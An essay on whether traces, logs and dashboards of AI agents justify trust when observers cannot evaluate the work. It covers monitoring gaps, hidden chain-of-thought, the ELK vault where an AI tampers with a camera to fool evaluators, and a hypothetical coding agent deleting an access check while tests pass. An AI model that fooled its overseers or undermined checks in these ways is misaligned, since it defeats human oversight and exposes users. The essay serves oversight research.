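# Can seeing everything an AI agent does justify trusting it, if the observer cannot judge what is seen?

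## What an AI agent leaves on record and what a dashboard shows

An AI agent is a software system, now usually built around a large language model, that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a terminal or a payment service. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) treat agency as a matter of degree: an image classifier has little, while a model that can plan and book a holiday has much more. Since nobody supervises each step, the people responsible for an agent's work mostly learn what it did from records the software keeps. Companies sell tools for displaying these records, and vendors and policy writers present the records as a reason to trust agents. Whether the records are a good reason for trust when the reader cannot tell good work from bad depends first on what they contain.

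Suppose a user asks an agent to buy two adult tickets to a museum for Saturday afternoon, for no more than €50. A full record of the run might look like this.

| Entry | What the record holds |
|---|---|
| Plan | Find a ticket page, check Saturday afternoon, buy two adult tickets if the total is under €50 |
| Search | Query: "museum tickets Saturday" |
| Search result | First link: a ticket reseller. Second link: the museum's own site |
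| Page read | Reseller's page: 14:00 slot free, €22 each, no refunds |
| Reasoning | "€44 is under the limit. The museum's own site may be cheaper, but this will do." |
| Tool call | Purchase: two adults, Saturday 14:00, saved card |
| Result | Order confirmed, €44 charged |
| Final answer | "Your two tickets for Saturday at 14:00 are booked, for €44." |

The whole table is a trace, the step-by-step record of one agent run; some researchers call it a transcript. The plan and the reasoning entry belong to the chain of thought, the text a model writes as it works through a task before it acts or answers. The programmer Armin Ronacher points out that there is nothing exotic about this text. The model writes it to a scratchpad ahead of the final answer, and the surrounding software routes it into a separate stream. (Whether it reflects what actually led the model to act is another matter.)

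Real traces run much longer. OpenAI's *Tracing*, a guide to the company's trace viewer, describes a session in which a main agent hands parts of a small job to two helper agents. The job took 97 seconds, and its trace has three agent entries, eleven model responses and ten tool calls. The session used 252,468 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. About 2,700 of those were output. The rest were input, much of it presumably the same conversation fed back to the model at each step.

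Few people would read a whole trace, so most observers see traces through a dashboard, which here means any display that selects, summarises or charts agents' traces for a human. In OpenAI's dashboard, the viewer searches for a session by model, status or date, opens it, and clicks on a step to see its inputs, outputs, duration and outcome.

### From the run to the screen

A dashboard depends on capture, storage, selection, summary and alerts, and information can drop out at each of these steps.

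The code that records an agent's model responses and tool calls saves only what its programmer chose to save. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, part of an open standard for logging software activity, recommends saving details such as the model's name, the tool's name, token counts and the type of any error by default. It recommends leaving out prompts, model outputs, tool arguments and tool results unless the developer switches them on, because such text is bulky, expensive to store and often private. Under those defaults, the record of the museum run would be a list of model calls and tool calls with no errors, and it would omit the price and the notice about refunds. OpenAI's viewer shows more, because tracing is on by default and covers the content of each step.

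Coverage also depends on where the logging code runs. *AgentSight* (2025) describes two kinds of logging tools. Tools inside the agent's own application record its prompts and tool calls but miss what happens in other processes on the same machine. Tools at the level of the operating system record these actions but have no information about the agent's purpose, so a harmless task and a malicious one can look the same. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, reviewed 90 studies and found that agent logs usually include inputs, outputs and timings. They less often include the agent's reasoning or the permissions under which it acted, and their records of links between cooperating agents are incomplete. A log can therefore record every detail of the ticket purchase but not whether the user had authorised the agent to spend money. Wang and colleagues conclude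 that a detailed log is not necessarily sufficient evidence.

How long an agent's records last depends on how they are stored. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026) examines Agentverse, a platform that hosts agents, and finds that it keeps only a rolling window of recent log lines, with no searchable history. Chan and colleagues note that some cloud providers offer business customers a no-logging option, which in Google's case meant deletion after 72 hours. Short-lived logs can be deleted before a slow harm becomes visible. Chan and colleagues give the example of an agent that screens and hires job candidates for years, whose bias might show only across many decisions.

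Somebody has to choose which runs a person looks at. In *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) argue that logging every model call, reasoning step and tool call is impractical for a bank that uses agents to take on new clients. They recommend heavier logging where the stakes are high, and cite the sampling that network security teams adopted, such as one data packet in a thousand. Sampling works for estimating how common something is, but it can easily miss a single bad run.

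A manager who filters by status and opens only failed runs will never open the museum run, because its status is "completed". Wang, Pei and colleagues (2026) warn in *Agent System Operations* against reading "completed" as success, since a coding agent can finish building a program that still contains bugs or does not do what the user asked for.

Summarizing most affects what observers take to be the agent's thinking. When OpenAI released its o1 model in September 2024, it hid the raw chain of thought from users. One reason it gave was competitive advantage. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison interpreted this as a wish to stop rivals from training on the reasoning. As a developer, he objected that he could no longer see how the model had handled his prompts.

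Other large providers have since done much the same. Anthropic's *Thinking*, the developer guide for the Claude models, states that no setting returns the raw chain of thought. Developers can request a summary written by a different model or receive an empty field, which is the default on newer models. Anthropic says that the summary preserves the key ideas and that the arrangement prevents misuse. Customers cannot check the first claim because they have no raw text to compare with the summary. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes a similar policy, with summaries only for developers who opt in, and Google's *Gemini thinking* also offers "thought summaries". Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the exception. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to return the full text from one of these models, and adds that the company's hosted models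 will not offer it for the time being.

For the museum run, a summary might read "Found tickets within budget and booked them." That is accurate but omits the remark that the museum's own site may be cheaper. Some displays show reasoning that the agent never wrote. Wang, Sun and colleagues describe a tool called Watson that reconstructs plausible reasoning from an agent's visible inputs and outputs, so its output is a guess about the agent.

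The last step is the alert, a rule or model that picks out an entry and flags it for a person. Agentverse had no alerts for unexpected behaviour. Ordinary alerts look for abnormal patterns in system logs, and Wang, Pei and colleagues consider them inadequate for failures peculiar to agents, such as a plan that rests on an invented fact. The museum run would not set off an ordinary alert, because the total was under the limit and no tool returned an error. OpenAI builds a trace only after the agent has finished its turn, so the answer can reach the user before the trace exists. Anyone who wants to step in earlier needs the separate feed of live events.

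### Three visibility measures

The best-known policy proposal comes from Chan and colleagues, who define visibility broadly, as information about where, why, how and by whom AI agents are used. For a single run, it means an observer's access to a record of what the agent did. They compare handing tasks to agents with other kinds of delegation. Employers supervise staff, and shareholders rely on financial audits because they cannot watch managers all day. People who use agents face a similar problem. Chan and colleagues assess three measures and expect something different from each.

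An agent identifier shows a third party that it is dealing with an agent, and possibly which one. For example, a bank could receive a unique ID with each payment an agent makes, along with a card listing the agent's test results, past incidents and permitted tools. Chan and colleagues expect identifiers to let the bank refuse the transaction or take precautions, and to let regulators count how often agents operate in risky settings. After a harm, investigators could trace the ID to the user, the developer and the deployer (the company that runs the agent for its users).

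Real-time monitoring software checks an agent's activity as it happens and flags or blocks what looks wrong. Chan and colleagues expect it to work best for breaches of clear rules, such as a leak of sensitive data, use of a forbidden tool or spending above a cap, because the software must classify each action immediately. A deployer could hold a large payment until the user approves it, much as banks suspend accounts when they suspect fraud. Such monitoring can run without storing anything, which matters to customers who refuse logs.

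Activity logs record some of an agent's inputs and outputs for later review. Investigators can use them to trace the cause of an incident, and researchers can use them to study slow effects. Reviewing old logs may also reveal a new kind of misbehaviour, which real-time monitors can then look for. More detail makes a log more useful, but Chan and colleagues note that it also costs more, intrudes further into users' lives, and takes more expertise to analyse.

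They do not call for immediate adoption, nor do they claim that anyone who reads a log can tell a sound agent from an unsound one. Discussing overreliance, they warn that users who lack the expertise to recognise a malfunction may not notice it. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, a plain-language summary of the paper, Chan adds that information is not enough to reduce risks, and that people also need workable processes for acting on it.

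### Four observers

Much therefore depends on who is reading. Observers differ in what they know and in how much of the record they can reach.

The everyday user who asked for the tickets sees the final answer and perhaps a summary of the reasoning. She knows best what she wants, so she can catch a booking for the wrong day, but she may be unable to judge a tax return or a computer program. A manager who reads charts about work outside his field is usually in the same position.

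A domain expert, such as an accountant reading that tax return, can judge the work itself. But she normally gets the same partial record as the user, and she may know little about how agents go wrong.

The developer's safety staff know how models misbehave, and their employer's systems hold the fullest data. Anthropic's servers, for example, can decrypt the full reasoning that customers receive only in encrypted form. But the staff lack the time to review so many runs, and they often don't know the subject a given agent was working on.

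An outside auditor examines a system or its developer and reports to someone else, such as customers or a regulator. The auditor can see only what the developer shares or what is available because the law requires logs to be kept. Chan and colleagues suggest limiting both the number of records an auditor can see and their level of detail, which can range from summary statistics to logs that identify individual users. These limits protect privacy, but two auditors of the same agent may end up judging quite different evidence.

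### The claim that visibility earns trust

Salesforce, which sells a platform for building agents, claims in *Agent Observability* that "observability is what unlocks transparency and trust". It distinguishes observability, a view of the agent's reasoning steps and choice of tools, from monitoring, which tracks figures such as uptime and error rates, and says both are needed. Salesforce reasons that an agent can fail without an error message, by giving a fluent wrong answer, and that developers can diagnose such a failure only if they can trace how the agent arrived at it.

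Salesforce's account is a sensible description of how engineers debug an agent when they already suspect a fault. As an argument for trust, it is marketing copy and is good evidence only of what vendors claim. The records it describes also contain less than it suggests. Salesforce ranks the record of the model's reasoning as the most critical part, but customers of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google get at most a summary of that reasoning. Salesforce also recommends OpenTelemetry's standards, which leave out the prompts and answers by default.

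Srikumar and Nguyen make the policy case for monitoring AI agents, which is that companies could detect failures and intervene before the damage is done. They report that the share of agent tools that take actions, such as editing files or executing financial transactions, rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. In March 2026, an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive company and user data for two hours before anyone caught it. They argue that restricting what agents can do in the first place would not replace monitoring, because restrictions depend on somebody having predicted the failure.

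This requires more of monitoring than Chan and colleagues do. They think real-time monitoring suits clear rules fixed in advance. An unforeseen failure may well leave marks in the record, but no rule exists to flag it, so someone has to recognise it. Srikumar and Nguyen partly concede this when they describe what happens after an alert. Software flags a possible violation while a bank's agent is taking on a client, and a human reviewer must then decide whether the agent's judgement was defensible or discriminatory. They write that this decision requires domain expertise as well as skill at sorting alerts.

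## The difference between seeing an action and being able to judge it

People who call an agent "transparent" tend to conflate four properties that matter separately to someone like the bank reviewer in Srikumar and Nguyen's example. An action is recorded if a record of it exists. That record is accessible if a given person can get it, legible if that person can follow it, and evaluable if that person can tell from it whether the agent behaved well. Having one of these properties does not guarantee the next.

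The raw reasoning of Anthropic's Claude models, for instance, is recorded but not accessible to customers. A program that an agent has downloaded and run may be accessible but not legible, because publishers often strip line breaks and meaningful names from code before releasing it. A trace entry that reads "Deducted the full cost of the home office" is legible to anyone who files a tax return, but most of them couldn't say whether the law allows the deduction, so for them the entry is not evaluable.

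A tax adviser could probably settle it with a question or two. Whether a record can be evaluated therefore depends on both the record and the observer, unlike its length or format, which depend only on the record.

Suppose a shop owner asks a coding agent to speed up the page where her customers look up their orders. The agent deletes one line, runs the shop's tests, which all pass, and reports that it has removed a duplicate security check. The owner understands every word of the report. The programmer who maintains the shop's software reads the same report and remembers that he removed the other copy of the check last spring. With both copies gone, any customer can read any other customer's order by changing a number in the web address. A skilled programmer from outside might not see the problem from the deleted line, but he would know to look for the other copy. So the maintainer's advantage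 is partly skill and partly knowledge of this one program. If the faster page no longer showed delivery dates, though, the owner would know better than the maintainer whether her customers minded.

### Outcome, process and intention

It also matters what the observer is trying to judge. The deleted line raises three separate questions.

| Object of judgement | Question about the deleted line | What the observer needs to know |
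|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Is the page faster, and are customers' orders still private? | What the owner wanted, and the actual state of the shop's software after the change |
| Process | Was deleting the line a sound and permitted way to speed up the page? | How such programs work, what the alternatives were, and what the agent had permission to change |
| Intention | Did the agent take the check for a duplicate, or did it delete the line for some other reason? | What actually led the model to delete the line |

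The outcome can be good even when the process is weak. In the museum run, the agent bought two tickets for the right afternoon, under the limit. But it never looked at the museum's own site, and it chose non-refundable tickets when nobody had told it that this was acceptable. A sound process can also end badly, for instance if the museum's staff go on strike that Saturday.

Outcomes usually take the least expertise to judge, but judging them requires access to the world, which a trace doesn't give. The buyer learns whether her tickets work when she gets to the door. Intention is the hardest of the three to judge from a trace, because the only entries that bear on it directly are the model's own words, and those may not reflect why it acted.

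### The vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary case in which the observer cannot judge even the outcome. An AI system runs the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and moving parts that guards a diamond. The owner can watch the room through a camera but can't work the machinery. The system's predictor uses the camera's images so far and a possible sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. Human evaluators rate these predicted images, a model learns to predict their ratings, and the system searches for actions that lead to images people would rate highly. The evaluators can follow some of the action sequences, but many are far too complicated, so they rely on the predicted images.

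A picture of the diamond on its pedestal gets a good rating whether the diamond is real, the diamond is fake, or the system has tampered with the camera. Nothing in the search favours the real diamond over a fake one or a tampered camera.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes two possible worlds. In one, a diamond is safe. In the other, someone has stolen it and hacked the camera watching it, so that the camera shows the same images as in the first. An evaluator who sees only these images must reach the same verdict in both worlds, so she must be wrong in one of them, however expert or attentive she is.

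Besides the images, her record includes the sequence of actions, which differs between an honest run and one in which the system tampers with the camera, but she can't follow it. The vault therefore combines two failures that need different remedies. The observer needs a better record if the current one would be the same whether the agent behaved well or badly. If the records differ but she can't interpret the difference, more of the same record won't help her, though a more capable observer might.

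Christiano and colleagues think it is sensible to add more cameras and other independent sensors, perhaps watching one another, but they don't want to depend on them. A sufficiently sophisticated plan might defeat them all, and it seems dangerous and unstable to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the owner's own security system.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" proposes getting the information from the predictor, the model that predicts what the camera will show. To predict what a hacked camera will show, the predictor must in some sense represent the hacking. One could therefore train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?", using easy cases in which people know the right answer. But two different reporters would pass this training equally well. The direct translator converts what the predictor represents into human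 terms, while the human simulator predicts what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions. Both give the same answers on the easy cases, because people are right about those. In a hard case, where the diamond is gone but a person would think it is still there, the human simulator answers that it is there.

Adding hard cases to the training doesn't solve this, since people would often label them wrongly. An observer who can't judge the hard cases may pass her mistakes on to the tool she trains to correct them. Christiano and colleagues claim only that this method doesn't rule out the human simulator, not that training would produce it. The vault is a thought experiment, so it doesn't show how often real systems behave this way.

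### Move 37

In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, played five games of Go against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, and won four. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid and try to surround territory. The rules are short and every stone is in plain view, so the match is a real case with no hidden facts.

On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone diagonally against one of Lee's, further from the edge than players normally would. Hassabis (2026) recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* that professional commentators at first thought it was a mistake. Quartz's *It’s not a human move*, written during the match, reported that some thought it must be a glitch. A participant in *what was so great about move 37*, a LessWrong discussion, describes how Michael Redmond, a professional of the highest rank who was commentating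 in English, put the stone on his demonstration board and then moved it elsewhere, apparently assuming that whoever was relaying the moves had clicked on the wrong point. Google estimated from its own data that the chance of a human playing the move was 1 in 10,000.

The move was recorded, accessible and legible to the commentators, who knew about as much about Go as anyone alive. But they lacked a feel for whether that kind of move works in that kind of position, and more detail about where the stone went could not have given them one.

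People still disagree about how good move 37 was. Hassabis, who leads DeepMind, calls it decisive and writes that about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo to win. The main developer of KataGo, a newer and stronger Go program, disagrees in the LessWrong discussion, writing that strong modern programs barely change their assessment of the game over move 37 and the next few moves, that both players had other options about as good, and that Lee's reply was fine. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reports that KataGo would have played one exchange of moves first and then the same move. The developer's account seems better, because anyone can download KataGo and repeat the analysis, whereas Hassabis was writing an anniversary piece for the company that built AlphaGo. Move 37 was probably a very good move that didn't decide the game.

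That verdict comes mostly from stronger programs, and people may never be able to restate it as an argument. KataGo's developer doubts that anyone can usefully explain the move in words, because its value depends on an intuition about how the resulting shapes will turn out over the next 50 to 100 moves. Almost no human would have considered the move, but it is one of the natural choices for a recent version of KataGo's neural network, which gives it a probability of about 25% before the program calculates any continuations.

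Observers also made, or came close to making, the opposite error of trusting a bad move. Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016) described an early AlphaGo move in the fifth game as one that "looked like a mistake, but could have been a creative and effective new move". Hassabis said at the time that the program had made a "bad mistake" early in that game. AlphaGo had already beaten Lee three times, and observers gave a move that looked bad the benefit of the doubt. Nextgov's *The AI That Has Nothing to Learn From Humans* (2017) reported that professionals were copying some of AlphaGo's unfamiliar opening moves in tournaments, although no one fully understood why they worked. The copied moves had not yet brought them clearly consistent wins.

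Observers who can't judge an action may reject a good one or accept a bad one, and the agent's reputation can influence them in either direction. These errors have different consequences for someone supervising an AI agent. A manager who stops every repair that looks odd will lose some good work. If he has learned that odd steps usually turn out to be clever, he may approve one that deletes a customer's data.

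### A proof whose steps all read well

A competent reader can judge each step of a long mathematical proof and still be unable to vouch for the whole. Suppose she checks a proof of 1,000 steps and is 99.9% sure of each one. If her possible errors are independent, the chance that every step is right is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. Real errors aren't independent, so the figure is only an illustration, but small doubts add up over a long record.

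A mistake can also lie in how the steps combine. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring countries match. At one point the argument swaps colours in two parts of the map. Each swap is valid on its own, but on some maps making one spoils the other. Mathematicians had the entire argument in print and the training to follow it, yet they generally accepted the proof until Percy Heawood pointed out the flaw in 1890.

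Each action in an agent's trace can be permitted even when the actions together cause harm. Suppose an agent has permission to read customer files, write summaries and post in a public channel. A reviewer who checks each entry against the permissions will approve all three actions, even if the agent has just published a customer's medical details. Software can check every step of a mathematical proof written in a suitable formal language, but no such language exists for most of what agents do.

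### Limits of the transparency ideal

The best-known general treatment of this gap, *Seeing without knowing* (Ananny and Crawford, 2018), predates today's agents. Ananny and Crawford examine the reasoning they find behind many demands for transparency, that observation produces insight and insight produces the knowledge people need to govern a system. They list ten limits of this ideal. Several concern the effects of releasing information, such as the risk of exposing vulnerable people, and six bear on whether an observer can judge what she sees.

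Ananny and Crawford's most relevant point here is that transparency can favour seeing over understanding. Drawing on research in education, they argue that people learn how a complex system behaves by interacting with it and changing its parts, and that looking inside is not enough. The shop owner would learn more from putting the deleted line back and trying the page again than from rereading the report. A dashboard that only displays traces doesn't let her do that.

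They also describe technical limits. Engineers had complete access to the image-recognition systems they had built and still couldn't locate the source of their failures, as when Google's photo app labelled Black people as gorillas. Some facts are also never recorded, as when a program computes a stand-in for a person's race in temporary memory and then discards it.

A record can be too long for an observer to judge. An organisation that has to hand over its records can print all of them, so that any incriminating page is buried in hundreds of reams of paper. A long agent trace has the same effect, even when nobody intends to conceal anything. More staff or better search can help, so this is one of the easier limits to overcome.

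Ananny and Crawford also object that transparency leaves individuals to find, interpret and weigh information. This objection applies to everyday users of an agent, who use it to avoid doing the work themselves. Even full disclosure of a system's code and data shows the system only at one moment, so an observer's judgment of an agent in March may not hold in June if the provider has replaced the model in between.

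Expertise is further hard to judge from outside because professionals rely partly on tacit knowledge that they can't spell out. Nguyen argues in *Transparency is Surveillance* that experts see things others can't, so the public loses some of the benefit of their expertise when it insists that they act only on reasons it can follow. Nguyen also acknowledges that experts whose work nobody else understands can lie, cheat and act on hidden biases. Similarly, a rule that AlphaGo could play only moves the commentators were able to justify would have excluded move 37. It would also have excluded some real blunders, which the commentators could not have distinguished from good moves like move 37 at the time.

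*Seeing without knowing* argues from history and examples and includes no experiments, so it can't establish how large these effects are. It proposes looking across a system, at the people and institutions around the code as well as the code itself. This gives observers more to examine, but someone still has to be able to judge what they find.

### How far partial understanding goes

One reply is that people can judge something without understanding everything about it. Christiano and colleagues rely on this point themselves. If an honest reporter answers that the diamond is gone, the evaluators can reject the plan without understanding how the tampering worked. In a comment on *ARC's first technical report*, the post that announced the vault problem, Cotra allows that the thief might use technology beyond human comprehension. The approach requires only that people can understand that the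 diamond is no longer in the room.

Go also supports the reply. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2024) tests the program on endgame puzzles whose special mathematical structure lets a solver compute the best move and the exact score, so a person who would lose every full game to KataGo can identify exactly where it goes wrong on them. *Champion Model Is No Go*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a program that researchers trained specifically to beat KataGo. Its moves lead KataGo to treat the game as already won and let it end while its opponent is ahead. Even a middling human player could counter those moves. Skill at Go evidently doesn't fall on a single scale, and an observer who is much weaker overall can catch some of a stronger system's errors.

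Ananny and Crawford accept that seeing a system's inner workings can bring insight and prompt further investigation. Bates, Kennedy, Medina Perea and colleagues (2024), in *Socially meaningful transparency in data-based systems*, build on their work after trying to write and illustrate accounts of public-sector data systems. They propose accounts that are relevant and useful to particular publics. For the shop owner, a useful account would leave out the duplicate check and tell her that the change affects who can see an order. Even though she can't judge the process, she could then test the outcome by logging in as two different customers and trying to open one's order from the other's account.

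This works only if somebody thinks to ask the right question. The owner had asked for a faster page and may never have thought about privacy. Partial judgement also requires observers to know the limits of their competence, and the commentators on move 37 had good reason to think they could judge a move in Go.

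## When being able to see justifies trust

The shop owner who can't tell what the deleted line did must still decide whether to keep the faster page. People regularly make decisions like this about doctors, mechanics and accountants, often sensibly. Whether a record of an agent's work can justify such a decision depends on what trust is and what it is based on.

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, reviewed research on how people use autopilots, industrial controllers and similar systems. They treat trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach her goals when the situation is uncertain and she stands to lose something. Reliance is behaviour, such as switching on the autopilot or letting the agent's change go live. An operator may trust a machine but not use it because she has no time to set it up, and an employee may use an agent she distrusts because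 her employer insists. Confidence is a degree of belief, such as being 95% sure that last night's run went well. In the model that Lee and See use, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. So a company that reports heavy use of its agents has measured reliance, which doesn't show that its customers trust the agents or have good reason to.

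People can trust automation too much or too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators, by contrast, rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See call trust well calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Trust should also be specific, so that an owner might trust a coding agent with page layout but not with access checks.

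Trust can match a system's abilities by luck, though. Jacovi and Miller (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, call trust warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. They call a system trustworthy if it can keep to a stated contract, such as "book what I asked for, within budget". Their test is to change the system and see whether the trust changes. Suppose a vendor replaces the model behind an agent with a much worse one, but the dashboard shows the same tidy timeline and the manager trusts the agent as much as before. His trust came from the display, so it was unwarranted even while the agent worked well. Jacovi and Miller cite a case in which an interface raised doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly improving their accuracy. Warranted trust rests on evidence that would have been different if the agent had been untrustworthy.

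A person can acquire warranted trust in a system by looking at how it reaches its decisions or how well it performs. Dashboards are mostly meant to support the first method, but it works only if she understands the system's real reasoning and already knows what good reasoning about the task looks like. A layperson could follow every branch of a small decision tree for prescribing a heart drug without knowing whether the doses are right. Jacovi and Miller conclude that such a person gains no trust from the reasoning, however simple the system is. She would have to rely on evidence of its performance instead, in which they include test results, results in use and an expert's opinion.

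### The argument from a clean record

Vendors who say that visibility earns trust rarely spell out why it should. Their argument seems to need four premises:

1. The record of the agent's runs is complete and true.
2. Someone reads it.
3. The reader can tell good behaviour from bad.
4. If the reader found bad behaviour, someone would act on it.

Therefore, if nobody has found bad behaviour in the record, trust in the agent is justified.

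The need to act on bad findings is easy to overlook when a record is clean, because there is nothing to act on. It still matters, because most people who rely on an agent learn about its record from somebody else. A manager who receives no incident reports learns little from their absence if his staff don't report the incidents they find.

When the observer can't evaluate the agent's work, the premise that the reader can tell good behaviour from bad fails outright. The other premises may still be true, but they no longer do much to justify trust. Someone still reads each entry but approves the bad ones along with the good. The company may have an excellent procedure for incidents and never use it, because nobody recognises an incident. The record may be complete, but this reader couldn't tell if something were missing. A programmer might notice that the agent never tested what happens when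 a stranger requests an order, but the shop owner wouldn't know that such a test should be there.

The argument also leaves out the runs nobody has read, including future ones. People want to trust an agent so that they can stop watching it, and Lee and See note that trust takes the place of supervision when direct observation becomes impractical. Someone who could judge every step before it took effect would hardly need to trust the agent. The record can justify trust in unread and future runs only if they resemble the runs in it, so a clean record of museum bookings is poor evidence about how the agent will handle tax returns.

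### How much "nothing flagged" is worth

A little probability shows how coverage and competence combine. Suppose someone reads a share r of an agent's runs, which she picks at random. If she opens a bad run, she flags it with probability d. If she opens a good run, she flags it by mistake with probability f. A bad run gets a flag only if she opens it and also recognises the fault, which has probability rd, so it escapes with probability 1 − rd. A good run escapes with probability 1 − rf. By Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief in light of evidence, learning that nobody flagged a given run changes the odds that it was good as follows:

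new odds = old odds × (1 − rf) / (1 − rd)

Suppose a manager starts 95% sure that any given run is good, or odds of 19 to 1. His reader catches half of the bad runs she reads and wrongly flags one in twenty of the good ones. If she reads 2% of runs, the lack of a flag on a run multiplies the odds that it is good by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, and his confidence rises to about 95.04%. If she reads every run, the multiplier is 0.95/0.5, or 1.9, and his confidence rises to about 97.3%.

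He would get different results with other readers from the same 95% starting point. The figures are invented, since only experiments can show how many errors real readers catch.

| Reader | Share read (r) | Bad runs flagged (d) | Good runs flagged (f) | Multiplier | Confidence if nothing flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middling, samples | 2% | 50% | 5% | 1.009 | 95.04% |
| Perfect, samples | 2% | 100% | 0% | 1.020 | 95.1% |
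| Middling, reads all | 100% | 50% | 5% | 1.9 | 97.3% |
| Expert, reads all | 100% | 95% | 5% | 19 | 99.7% |
| Cannot tell | Any | 5% | 5% | 1 | 95% |
| Suspicious of the wrong things | 100% | 5% | 10% | 0.947 | 94.7% |

If d equals f, the record doesn't change how much trust is justified, however much of it anyone reads. This is true of a reader who flags runs at random, and of one who never flags any because they all look fine to her. The multiplier exceeds 1 by r(d − f)/(1 − rd), so a bigger team or a faster dashboard, which raises only r, doesn't help unless the readers can tell good runs from bad ones. But even a perfect reader adds almost no evidence about a given run if she opens only one in fifty.

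A reader may be suspicious of the wrong things, as the commentators on move 37 were. If good runs look odd to her more often than bad ones do, her finding nothing odd should make the manager slightly less confident.

Sampling works better as evidence about the agent as a whole. Suppose the agent has made 1,000 runs, and the middling reader opens 20 at random and flags none. This would happen about 36% of the time if all the runs were good, and about 22% of the time if 5% were bad. The clean sample is therefore about 1.6 times as likely if all the runs are good, which is modest support for trusting the agent, including on the runs nobody read. The sample provides no such support if the reader flags bad runs no more often than good ones.

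A single value of d can mislead, because people catch some faults and miss others. The shop owner would almost always notice missing delivery dates but would never notice a missing access check. Averaging the two might make her look like a fair judge of the agent's work, but her d for privacy is zero, so her approval is no evidence that the work protects privacy. This is a good reason to ask, as Jacovi and Miller do, what exactly someone trusts a system to do.

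### Judging the source instead of the work

The philosopher Onora O'Neill (2002) makes a similar point about public institutions in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, a set of excerpts from her BBC lectures "A Question of Trust". She argues that people need both information and the means to judge it if they are to place trust well. She was criticising the league tables, targets and audits that British governments had imposed on schools, hospitals and universities. More openness can produce a flood of material that "provides little but confusion unless it can be sorted and assessed". If specialists do the sorting, the public has to trust the specialists first.

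O'Neill would rather have people trace a specific claim to its source and run some checks on it. She recalls that Socrates preferred talk to writing because readers can't question a text. She recommends that institutions give an account to people with enough time and experience to assess the evidence and report on it. Time and experience correspond roughly to the two quantities in the formula, since time lets a reader cover more runs and experience widens the gap between d and f.

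O'Neill also observes that trust seemed to fall in the same years that openness grew. This is weak support, partly because she argues that opinion polls are a poor guide to whom people actually trust, but her main argument doesn't depend on this observation.

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers how a layperson could choose between two experts who disagree, without becoming an expert herself. He discusses five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials and ratings, signs of bias, and track records. None of them requires her to know the answer to the disputed question.

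Experts' arguments are of limited help to a novice, because she cannot judge many of their premises. She can still notice when one expert answers every objection and the other answers none, which suggests that the first knows more. Goldman warns that quick, smooth replies are a less reliable sign, since coached witnesses give them too. They are even less reliable from a language model, which can produce a fluent defence of almost anything.

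Agreement is useful only if the people who agree are at least partly independent. Goldman shows this with the same kind of ratio as above. Suppose expert X believes a claim, and Y agrees. The novice should compare how likely Y was to agree if the claim is true with how likely he was to agree if it is false. If the two are equal, Y is what Goldman calls a "non-discriminating reflector" of X, and his agreement adds no evidence, whether he follows X always or only 40% of the time. By this reasoning, ten managers who approve an agent after reading the same summary provide little more evidence than one. Coady objects in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle isn't true in general and that its proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. There can be exceptions if Y is good at choosing whom to follow, because his choice of X is then some evidence in X's favor. But the managers didn't choose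 their summary, so this exception doesn't apply to them.

An observer who relies on an expert's credentials must still decide whether to trust whoever awarded them. Bias is often easier for an outsider to detect. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. A buyer who can't assess a vendor's account of its agent can at least see that the vendor wrote it and may be biased.

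Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be a novice's best evidence. Novices can use it even if they can't judge the expert's answers when they're given, because they can sometimes check them later. Few people could work out whether Santa Fe will have an eclipse on a given day in 2130, but anyone standing in the street there that day will know. Similarly, a driver who can't diagnose an engine can tell whether it starts after the repair. A mechanic who keeps naming the right repair out of many possible ones is probably not guessing.

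Goldman calls his conclusion mixed, since a juror, for example, can't go and research the expert witnesses' records. The philosopher Nguyen is more pessimistic. He reports that juries tend to trust a show of confidence more than real expertise, and he largely accepts the argument that a whole public can't reliably identify experts. But he makes an exception for fields with a "litmus test", a success that outsiders can recognise, such as a basketball team winning. People who use an agent for the same errand every week are in a better position than Goldman's juror if the errand has such a test.

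### When the work adapts to the observer

Watching people can change what the observer sees. O'Neill worries about its effect on the reasons people give. Employers who know that others will read their references write bland ones, and public reports may play down sensitive facts. Nguyen argues that watching can also change what people do, because experts who have to justify themselves to non-experts feel pressure to do only what they can explain simply.

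Nguyen describes this pressure in stages. In the mildest, a doctor acts on trained instinct and afterwards writes down a reason that fits the official criteria. If overseers can check the stated reasons independently, experts have to limit themselves to actions that pass the check. In the most intrusive cases, experts start to pursue the public criterion for its own sake. His examples include charities that cut staff they needed because a rating site penalised overheads. Another is the US State Department's reports on human trafficking, which count arrests and convictions. A country that reduces trafficking by reducing poverty will convict fewer traffickers and so appear to be failing.

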